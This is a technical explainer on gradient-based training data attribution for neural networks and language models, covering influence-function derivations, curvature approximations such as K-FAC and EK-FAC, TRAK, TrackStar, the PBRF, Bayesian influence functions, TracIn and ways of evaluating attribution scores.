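# Gradient-Based Training Data Attribution: Methods and Limits

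## What training data attribution asks and how answers are checked

Training data attribution traces a model's output back to the examples the model learned from. Researchers use it to clean and select training data, and to find which passages a model's factual answers came from. Its ideas come from 1970s statistics, and researchers now apply them to language models with billions of parameters.

Suppose a program that summarizes news receives an article about England and produces a summary about China. The program learned from about 200,000 pairs of articles and summaries, and the error may come from a small share of them. For example, one pair might match a report on England's football match against Norway with a summary in which China reach the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup. Fixing the program requires finding the faulty pairs. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive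 Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, created this situation on purpose by swapping country names in summaries. They kept track of the altered summaries so that they could check which methods found them.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a summary is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6. Log-probabilities closer to zero mean more likely text.

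The loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. For language models, it is normally the negative log-probability of the text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter alone increases. To train a model, engineers compute the gradient on a small batch of examples, move every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat many thousands of times. They save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way.

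Training usually has two phases. Pretraining comes first, takes the longest, and uses a huge general collection of text. Fine-tuning is shorter and trains the model on a narrower task, such as writing summaries. An attribution question can concern either phase, but a pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of examples to search, compared with hundreds of thousands in the summarizer's fine-tuning data.

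All of these examples change the same parameters. An update that makes "China" more likely in a summary of a trade story may also make it more likely in a summary of a football match, while other updates change the same parameters in the opposite direction. The final parameters don't record which examples changed them.

### The counterfactual question

The usual question in training data attribution is how a model's prediction would change if someone altered or removed one training example (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). The prediction being studied is called the query, and an attribution method gives each training example a score for that query. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) interpret the size of the score as the strength of the example's effect and the sign as its direction. An example that makes the query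 output more likely is called a proponent, and one that makes it less likely is called an opponent.

Papers measure different quantities, so the meaning of a score's sign varies. Zhu and Cangelosi score the effect on the loss, so a positive score marks an example that makes the prediction worse. The same example would get a negative score if they measured the effect on the log-probability. When the query is an error, such as "China", its proponents are the examples to remove, because they support the wrong answer.

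The choice of query also matters a lot. Any example that teaches the model to write about football raises the log-probability of the whole faulty summary, even if the example has nothing to do with confusing England and China. An alternative query is the difference in log-probability between the faulty summary and a corrected one that says "England". But writing the correction requires knowing the right answer, and for many outputs nobody knows it.

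### Causing an output and resembling it

The obvious way to look for the source of a text is to search for similar text. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, does this by counting shared words. For a query *q* and a training passage *d* it computes

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

Here *f(w,d)* is the number of times the word *w* occurs in the passage, and IDF(*w*) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The fraction levels off as a word repeats and is smaller for longer passages, and the settings *k* and *b* control these effects. The formula does not use the model, so BM25 would return the same ranking for a model that had never seen the corpus. This makes it a useful baseline. If a gradient method cannot beat it, the comparison gives no evidence that the gradients capture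 more than word overlap.

In practice, a method can be better at finding passages that state a fact but worse at finding passages that influence the model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) took about 5,400 facts and searched all 365 million passages of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining corpus for each one, using BM25 and their own gradient method, TrackStar. BM25 ranked a passage that states the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one extra step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%.

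Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved explain the gap. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. It does not state his native language, but it could well push a model towards answering "Dutch".

The one-step test has a weakness, however. It measures what one more exposure does at the end of training, which is not the same as what the model would have been without the passage. It is also close to what a gradient score computes in the first place, so the comparison leans somewhat towards TrackStar. The result is good evidence that passages stating a fact need not be the ones that move the model most. It is weaker evidence that TrackStar found the passages from which the model actually learned. (Readers who go to the paper should know that Chang and colleagues keep the word "attribution" for finding passages that state a fact, and call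 the causal effect "influence". Most of the field uses "attribution" for the causal question.)

### Deletion in regression

Statisticians studied the same question for much smaller models. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the data. The influence curve is essentially the first derivative of that function, and it describes how the estimate responds to a slight change in the data at one point.

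Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, went at it by deletion: remove one data point, fit the regression again, and measure how far the estimated coefficients move. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, is

$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{V(\hat Y_i)}{V(R_i)}$$

where *p* is the number of coefficients and *t* says how badly the line fits point *i*, in units of the expected error. The ratio of variances says how much weight the point's position gives it in fixing the line. A point needs some of both to matter. Cook's example was a set of economic figures for the United States from 1947 to 1962. The worst-fitting year was 1956, with a distance of 0.23. The year whose removal moved the estimate furthest was 1951, at 0.61, and Cook remarks that it was the first full year of the Korean War. So a badly predicted example and an influential one can be two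 different things, in regression as in language models.

Cook's formula gives an exact answer using only quantities from the original fit, so the regression doesn't need to be run again. Neural networks have no comparable formula. One must either retrain the model, which takes a lot of compute, or use an approximation such as the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017.

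### Measures of success

The leave-one-out effect applies Cook's deletion to any model. It is the change in the query after retraining without one example. It is hard to use as a standard for judging attribution scores because it requires too much computation and the results are noisy. Measuring it for every example in the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched would require 365 million pretraining runs. Even two runs on identical data end with different parameters, because training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. Deng and colleagues report that a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several runs.

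*TRAK* (2023), a paper on attribution at scale, introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a test that removes many examples at once and requires less compute.

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Retrain the model on each subset, preferably several times with different random seeds, and record the average output for the query.
3. Predict each subset's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
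4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, and average it over many queries.

Spearman rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Here is a toy case with invented numbers. Four training examples have scores for the output "China": A has 3, B has 1, C has −2 and D has 0. Three subsets of two examples each give this:

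| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability of "China" after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 2 | −3.0 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 3 | −2.5 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in ranks for each subset and *m* is the number of subsets, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Three subsets are too few to compare methods, because without ties the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, retrained on each as many times as the budget allowed, and averaged over up to 2,000 queries.

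In the toy case, the last two subsets differ by only 0.5 in log-probability, so their order means little if a change of random seed can move the output that much. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) quantify the effect of this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let λ be the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let *R* be the number of retrainings per subset. The measured ordinary correlation is then its true value divided by √(1 + λ/*R*), and the rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. They estimate λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.19 for a language model on a sentence-pair task. With five retrainings per subset, which is common practice, the measured correlation is about 77% of its true value for the image classifier and about 98% for the language model. LDS scores from different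 tasks are therefore hard to compare unless they are corrected for noise. Vary and colleagues provide a correction for noise and another for the bias that comes from using few subsets. With the second correction, 32 subsets gave the image classifier's score as accurately as 96 had without it.

The LDS has two limits that more retraining does not remove. Multiplying all four scores in the toy case by a hundred leaves the LDS at 0.5, so a method can do well while being wildly wrong about how large the effects are. The LDS also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared predictors on this point. One of them ranked subsets with a correlation of 0.738 when it predicted each subset's outcome directly, but only 0.386 when it summed one score per example. In that experiment, summing lost a good part of what the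 predictor captured, as one would expect if examples reinforce or offset one another.

When researchers know beforehand which training examples are faulty, they can use simpler measures. Precision among the top *k* is the share of the *k* highest-scoring examples that are faulty, so if seven of the top ten are swapped summaries, precision is 0.7. Recall is the share of all faulty examples that are among those *k*. Plotting precision against recall for every *k* gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the ranking in one number. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of faulty examples in the data. In the England-China test, faulty examples made up 1.168% of the training set, and random ordering scored 1.15%.

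Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random faulty example outranks a random clean one. When faults are rare, this measure can greatly overstate how well a method works. If a ranking scattered all 2,383 England-China swaps evenly through its top tenth, the ROC area would be about 95%, but a person checking that tenth would read some 20,000 summaries and find nearly nine in ten of them clean. The area under the precision-recall curve would be about 12%.

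### Five kinds of evidence

Retraining tests, such as LDS, check whether scores predict what happens when the training data change. They address the counterfactual question directly, but they take so much compute that they are mostly limited to small models. Tests with planted errors check something narrower, whether a method can find a cause that somebody put there. The true cause is known with certainty, but the errors are artificial, and success with swapped country names may not carry over to the mistakes that occur in ordinary data.

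One can also remove a known property from the corpus, for instance by deleting every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, and train a model on the rest. If the model still prefers the acceptable sentence in a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in that construction, then direct examples were not necessary and the search for a source has to extend beyond them. Controlled comparisons show which part of a method is responsible for its results by holding the model and data fixed and varying one part, such as which weights enter the score or whether the method uses a reference output (one known to be right).

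For the largest models, researchers can often only compute scores and read the highest-scoring examples. This can show what kinds of text score highly and suggest hypotheses about where a behaviour came from. It cannot establish that the model would have behaved differently without those examples.

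## How the influence function is derived and what it estimates

Cook's formula gives the exact effect of deleting a point from a regression. For a neural network, the nearest substitute is a derivative that measures how fast the trained parameters would shift as one example's weight in the training loss changes. Extrapolating from this derivative gives an estimate of the effect of deleting the example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) set out this calculation for modern models, and most gradient-based attribution scores are versions of its formula.

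### The derivation

Write *L*(*z*, θ) for the loss on example *z* when the parameters are θ. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over *n* examples,

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε. The best parameters become θ̂(ε), which minimize *J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

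$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that derivative gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how the training loss curves around θ̂. Multiplying by its inverse gives the shift in the parameters:

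$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Nobody can read much from a shift in a billion parameters, so the last step turns it into a shift in the query. If *f*(θ) is the quantity under study, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Deleting the example means setting ε = −1/*n*, so the predicted change in the query is this derivative times −1/*n*.

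Proponents have positive values if *f* is the log-probability of the query output. Koh and Liang let *f* be the loss on a test example, so theirs are negative. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also use the loss but consider lowering the example's weight, which flips the sign back. With *q* for the query, the version in which proponents are positive is

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

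### Three numbers and their mean

A simple model is a single number θ fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(*z* − θ)² for each data point *z*. The best θ is the mean, 3. Without the 6, the mean would be 1.5, so the true effect of deleting it is to change θ by −1.5.

The gradient of the loss on the data point 6 is θ − *z* = 3 − 6 = −3, and the second derivative of the average loss is 1. The derivative of θ̂ with respect to ε is therefore −1 × (−3) = 3. Multiplying by ε = −1/3 gives an estimated change of −1, which has the correct sign but is only two thirds as large as the actual change.

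Deleting a number *z* from any list of *n* numbers with mean *m* changes the mean by (*m* − *z*)/(*n* − 1), while the influence estimate of that change is (*m* − *z*)/*n*. The true change is larger by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1). This factor is 1.5 for three numbers, about 1.01 for a hundred, and 1.000005 for the news summarizer's 200,000 training pairs.

The gap arises because the deleted example also contributed to the curvature. In their longer derivation, Koh and Liang write the curvature as *H* + ε∇²*L*(*z*), then drop the second term because it matters less as ε shrinks. Keeping that term here gives a curvature of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and an estimate of exactly −1.5.

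The gap between the estimated and true change returns when someone deletes a large group. If they delete half of the numbers, the sum of the influence estimates is only half of the true change, however long the list is. This error would not lower the LDS, because the factor is the same for every subset of the same size. In a neural network, the loss isn't a simple parabola, so the error for large groups need not be a constant factor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the influence function as "inherently a local reweighting analysis".

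### The role of the curvature

The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other training examples. In directions where the training loss curves sharply, moving the parameters would worsen the fit to many of those examples, so the gradient from one example moves the parameters very little. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points. In a flat direction, a gradient of the same size moves the parameters much further.

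"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" illustrates the effect of the Hessian with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image of a 7 counts as helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7, and every 1 counts as harmful. With the Hessian, many of the 7s count as harmful too, because they look so different from the test image that training on them makes the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

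A Hessian has one row and one column per parameter. For a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, which take up about four million terabytes at four bytes each. The time to invert a matrix also grows with the cube of its width. But computing the score requires only the product of the inverse with one vector. Koh and Liang compute that product once per query, using the query's gradient, and then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. The practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate the inverse-vector product.

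The option that takes the least computation is to replace *H* with the identity matrix, which leaves a plain dot product of two gradients, often called GradSim. TracIn adds up such products over saved checkpoints. Ignoring curvature in this way can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The query has gradient (1, 1), example A has gradient (3, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 1). GradSim ranks A above B, with scores of 3 and 1, but multiplying by the inverse of *H* reduces A's score to 0.03 and leaves B's at 1.

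| Matrix in the formula | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 | 1 |
| *H* | 0.03 | 1 |
| *H* plus 1 on the diagonal | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| *H* plus 100 on the diagonal | 0.015 | 0.0099 |

A has the larger gradient, but that gradient is for a weight that the rest of the data tightly constrains. B therefore has the higher score when the formula includes curvature.

The last two rows show damping, which adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry before inversion. Without it, a direction with curvature near zero would produce enormous scores. But a large λ outweighs the measured curvature, and at λ = 100 example A ranks first again. The derivation above does not determine the value of λ.

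A small λ does not help if the Hessian has strongly negative curvature. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) gives an example from a vision-language model. The researchers ran an iterative solver on the raw Hessian for 10, 40 and then 160 steps, and the largest influence score went from 0.19 to 0.35 to 3.31 instead of settling. Most researchers therefore use the Gauss-Newton Hessian,

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i^{\top}C_i\,Y_i$$

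where *Y* holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and *C* is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses *C* is never negative, so *G* plus any positive damping has an inverse.

### Iterative solvers and factored matrices

An iterative solver finds the product of an inverse matrix with a vector *v* without ever writing the matrix down. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication costs about as much as a gradient. Conjugate gradients, the textbook method, goes through the whole training set at every step. Koh and Liang got faster results from LiSSA, which uses a random batch each time. It starts with *r*₀ = *v* and repeats

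$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}$$

where *G̃* is the estimate of *G* from the current batch, and α is a scale small enough for the values to converge. Multiplying the final value by α gives the answer.

In one dimension, with damped curvature 0.5, α = 1 and *v* = 1, the first four values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach 1/0.5 = 2. With curvature 0.01, the correct value is 100, but the fourth value is 3.94. Stopping early therefore underestimates the result in flat directions, much as extra damping would. Accurate answers can take thousands of steps, and each new query needs a new run.

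In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues started from Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). They fitted a simplified curvature matrix once and reused it for every query, which let them compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Consider a layer with *M* inputs and *P* outputs, and so *MP* weights. For a single token, the gradient on a weight is the product of two numbers: the activation that enters through the weight, and the gradient on the output that the weight feeds. K-FAC averages the products of pairs of activations into an *M* × *M* matrix *A*, and the products of pairs of output gradients into a *P* × *P* matrix *S*. It then approximates the layer's part of *G* as

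$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S,\qquad (A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, a matrix containing every entry of *A* times every entry of *S*. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10¹² entries, while the two factors together have two million. The factors are easy to invert, and a computer never needs to build the full matrix.

K-FAC treats activations and output gradients as independent and ignores curvature that links different layers. More data cannot correct the errors these two assumptions cause. K-FAC also requires output gradients for labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the training labels instead produces a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues consider less suitable. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, the damped inverse of the empirical Fisher was close to a multiple of the identity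 outside the directions that its sample of gradients covered, so it made almost no curvature correction there.

EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of *A* ⊗ *S* but measures the curvature along each one directly. For example, if *A* has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and *S* has eigenvalues 3 and 1, K-FAC uses the four products 12, 4, 3 and 1 as the curvatures. EK-FAC replaces each product with the average squared gradient along the corresponding eigenvector. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that EK-FAC's approximation is provably at least as close to the layer's true matrix as K-FAC's, measured by the total squared error of the entries.

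Measuring the eigenvalues directly is useful for language models because every token in a passage uses the same weights, so the tokens' gradients add up. Over *T* tokens, the average squared sum grows like *T* if the gradients are independent and like *T*² if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expect the gradients to be strongly correlated in directions related to a passage's topic and weakly correlated in directions related to grammatical roles. They fit the eigenvalues to the summed gradients, which captures these differences between directions.

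Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC and conclude that it is much more accurate than LiSSA for large models. However, their proof assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are correct and only its eigenvalues are wrong. Because of EK-FAC's independence assumptions, the eigenvectors may be wrong too, so the bound leaves out a major source of error. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. They held the attention weights fixed, so their scores miss any influence through those weights.

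### Compressed gradients

Even with a fast approximation of the curvature, a search needs the gradient of every training example. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. For some searches, they considered only the 10,000 passages with the most word overlap with the query, which misses influential passages that share few words with it. For others, they processed many queries together so that each training gradient could be used for all of them. Storing full gradients isn't practical either, because each one is as large as the part of the model it covers. *LoRIF* (2026) describes storing or recomputing gradients as a separate bottleneck for repeated queries.

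*TRAK* reduces the size of each gradient *g* by multiplying it by a random matrix *P*, which gives a short vector φ = *P*ᵀ*g* with *k* entries. Random projections roughly preserve dot products. The method treats the network near its final parameters as a linear model whose inputs are these gradients. The task then becomes logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good approximation to the leave-one-out effect. In simplified form, the score of training example *i* is

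$$\tau_i(q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The rows of Φ are the compressed gradients of the training examples, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to an example's correct answer. The gradients are of the model's output, and the factor 1 − *p* accounts for how the loss changes with that output. An example whose correct answer the model predicts with near certainty therefore scores close to zero. ΦᵀΦ is the autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients. It replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert directly.

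The original logistic-regression formula also has a denominator that corrects for the example's own contribution to the curvature, like the term that turned −1 into −1.5 above. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that TRAK's developers dropped the denominator, along with a weighting matrix, after finding that neither affected how well the scores predict.

However, compression can lose the signal. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a simplified model with *d* parameters. Projecting to *k* dimensions can shrink an influential example's score to about *k*/*d* of its original size, and if *k* is too small, the score can't be distinguished from the scores of unrelated examples. To avoid this, *k* must be much larger than *d* divided by the squared length of the true coefficient vector, so a stronger signal allows more compression.

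TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, makes further changes. It computes a vector for each example and scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$u(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{u(z)\cdot u(q)}{\lVert u(z)\rVert\,\lVert u(q)\rVert}$$

*V* is the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer has already estimated during training. Dividing the gradient by the square root of *V* keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. *P* then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, and *R* is the autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients. Both vectors include a factor of *R*⁻¹ᐟ², so their product includes *R*⁻¹.

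Chang and colleagues found that the top results still included passages that mostly matched the wording of the question template. They therefore computed *R* partly from the training passages and partly from the queries, with 90% or 99% of the weight on the queries. This reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share. It also makes a passage's score for one query depend on the other queries in the set, unlike in the original formula.

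### Normalized scores

An example with a very large gradient can rank near the top for many unrelated queries. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite address this in *RelatIF* (2020). Plain influence, they found, tends to return atypical or misclassified examples that have little to do with the query. One of their relative scores is equivalent to the normalization in TrackStar:

$$\text{relative score}(z,q)=\frac{\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)}}$$

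The denominator comes from limiting how much each example can raise the average training loss. Giving *z* extra weight ε shifts the parameters by −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*), which raises that loss by about ½ε²∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). If each example gets the weight that raises the loss by the same fixed amount, the change in the query is proportional to the relative score. TrackStar also divides by the length of the query's vector, which does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every training example.

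If an example's gradient becomes ten times larger, its plain score also becomes ten times larger, but its relative score stays the same. Ranking by relative score makes the top results more specific to the query, but this score no longer estimates the effect of deleting the example. If one badly mislabelled example causes an error, normalization may lower its rank. The RelatIF paper suggests looking at both rankings when the data may contain spurious examples.

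### Assumptions that fail in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that training reaches it. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions. A network often has more parameters than its training data can determine, so many settings fit equally well. The curvature is zero along the directions that connect these settings, so *H* has no inverse. The curvature can also be negative in other directions. Engineers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting, so the gradient is not zero and the first equation of the derivation does not hold.

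Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence function describes changes around the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they are.
- Retraining without an example also continues training on everything else, which changes an unfinished model whether or not anyone deletes an example.
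- The formula extends a straight line from an infinitesimal change to a full deletion.
- The solver only approximates the product with the inverse.

In neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference across tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. Bae and colleagues call these parts gaps rather than errors because they come from comparing different quantities. They also identified a quantity that the damped formula approximates well.

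### The proximal Bregman response function

Let θˢ be the final parameters, whether or not training had finished. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimize a new objective:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^{s})+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^{2}$$

*D* is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on a training example has moved from its output at θˢ. If *y* is the new output, *yˢ* the old one, *t* the correct answer and ℓ the loss, then

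$$D=\ell(y,t)-\ell(y^{s},t)-\nabla\ell(y^{s},t)^{\top}(y-y^{s})$$

For squared error, ℓ = ½(*y* − *t*)², this simplifies to ½(*y* − *yˢ*)², which does not depend on the label *t*. The current predictions *yˢ* in effect replace the original training labels.

The middle term changes the weight of the example under study, and a negative ε corresponds to removing it. The last term penalizes movement of the parameters themselves. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the divergence and the distance penalty are never negative, and both are zero at θˢ. So the trained parameters are the exact minimum when ε = 0, even if training stopped early, and the derivation works again. It gives

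$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^{s})$$

This is the damped Gauss-Newton formula that researchers were already using. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the formula is exact for the PBRF. That holds for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but estimating the effect of deleting the example still requires linear extrapolation.

The PBRF measures how the model's behavior on the query would change if the finished model were nudged to do slightly worse on one training example, while its parameters and its predictions on the training data stayed as close as possible to what they are now. Leave-one-out retraining instead shows what the model would have been like if it had been trained without the example.

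Bae and colleagues tested the distinction by deleting single examples from a training set of handwritten digits, 20 deletions per network, and comparing the resulting changes in test loss with the influence estimates. For a network with two hidden layers, the estimates correlated at 0.98 with the PBRF and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. For ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.09. Twenty deletions are few and leave-one-out effects are noisy, so the exact correlations with retraining mean little. The agreement with the PBRF is more convincing because it held for all five networks, although one had a rank correlation of only 0.52.

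Whether this makes the scores useful depends on their purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples just as well, and that leaving out the effects of longer training is an advantage. But someone who plans to delete data and retrain needs to know what retraining would do. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF captures training. They expect influence functions to miss large changes in how a network works, such as the formation of new circuits.

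Under the PBRF, an example can get a small score because many others teach the same thing. Suppose 2,000 training pairs all teach a summarizer to write "China" for "England". If the objective reduces the weight of one pair, the other 1,999 still sustain the faulty predictions, so each pair scores low even though together they cause the error. Leave-one-out retraining has the same problem, and Sindlinger and colleagues list missed group effects among its known weaknesses. Adding up the small scores only partly solves this. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples.

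### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by replacing the single trained model with a cloud of similar ones. They define a probability distribution over parameters,

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^{2}\Big)$$

which favours parameters that fit the training data and lie close to the trained model. The constant γ controls how close. The Bayesian influence of an example is the rate at which the average of *f* over this distribution changes as the example's weight increases. By a standard result from statistical physics, that rate is a covariance:

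$$\text{BIF}(z,f)=-\text{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big)$$

If *f* is the log-probability of the query, this equals the covariance between the loss on the training example and the loss on the query. Suppose three sampled models have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on the training example and 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5 on the query. The covariance is 0.05, which is positive because parameters that fit one text well also tend to fit the other. A positive covariance means the training example is a proponent.

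To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues start from the trained model and repeatedly take small training steps, adding random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. After each step they record the losses on the training examples and queries. If the loss around θ̂ had a simple bowl shape, the covariance of these recorded losses would reduce mainly to the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. The covariance also reflects more complicated shapes, which a single matrix of second derivatives cannot describe. The method works with any differentiable network, including the attention layers that EK-FAC usually leaves out.

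In retraining tests, the sampling-based method performed about as well as EK-FAC on a small image classifier but worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. Standard guarantees for this kind of sampling may not hold for neural networks, so the samples can misrepresent the distribution. The results also depend on γ and on a second constant that scales the training loss, and there is no established way to choose either. Both constants help define the distribution, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated, not just the accuracy of the estimate.

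Computation also limits the method, because every sampled model must process all the training examples and queries under study. It therefore suits small datasets better than searches of a whole corpus. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list its current limits as about 50 million tokens of data and models of about 3 billion parameters. TrackStar's corpus had 160 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many.

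## Scores computed along the training run

Trajectory-based methods compute what each example contributed to the updates that produced the model. The influence function, by contrast, describes changes around a minimum that neural networks rarely reach. Trajectory-based methods don't require training to have converged or the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), because each update has a definite effect wherever the parameters are. They can also use information that the final parameters don't record, such as when the model saw an example and how long each step was, which depends on the learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient in each update).

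### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. Suppose each update in a training run uses one example. An example's ideal score is the total fall in the query's loss over the updates that used it. If the query's loss starts at 5 and ends at 1, the scores of all the examples add up to exactly 4.

Measuring this directly would require knowing the query during training, so TracIn estimates each fall from gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*, θ), where η is the learning rate. For a short step, this lowers the query's loss by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. The score is therefore

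$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t\,:\,z\text{ used at }t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Proponents have positive scores. If each update averages over a batch of *b* examples, every term also has a factor of 1/*b*. For a small handwritten-digit classifier, the estimated and actual changes in loss per update had a correlation of 0.978.

This sum still needs the parameters at every step. In practice, researchers add up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints, as if the model saw each example once between one checkpoint and the next. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this may make the scores less accurate. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients are tiny after convergence. In their digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than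 the last checkpoint did.

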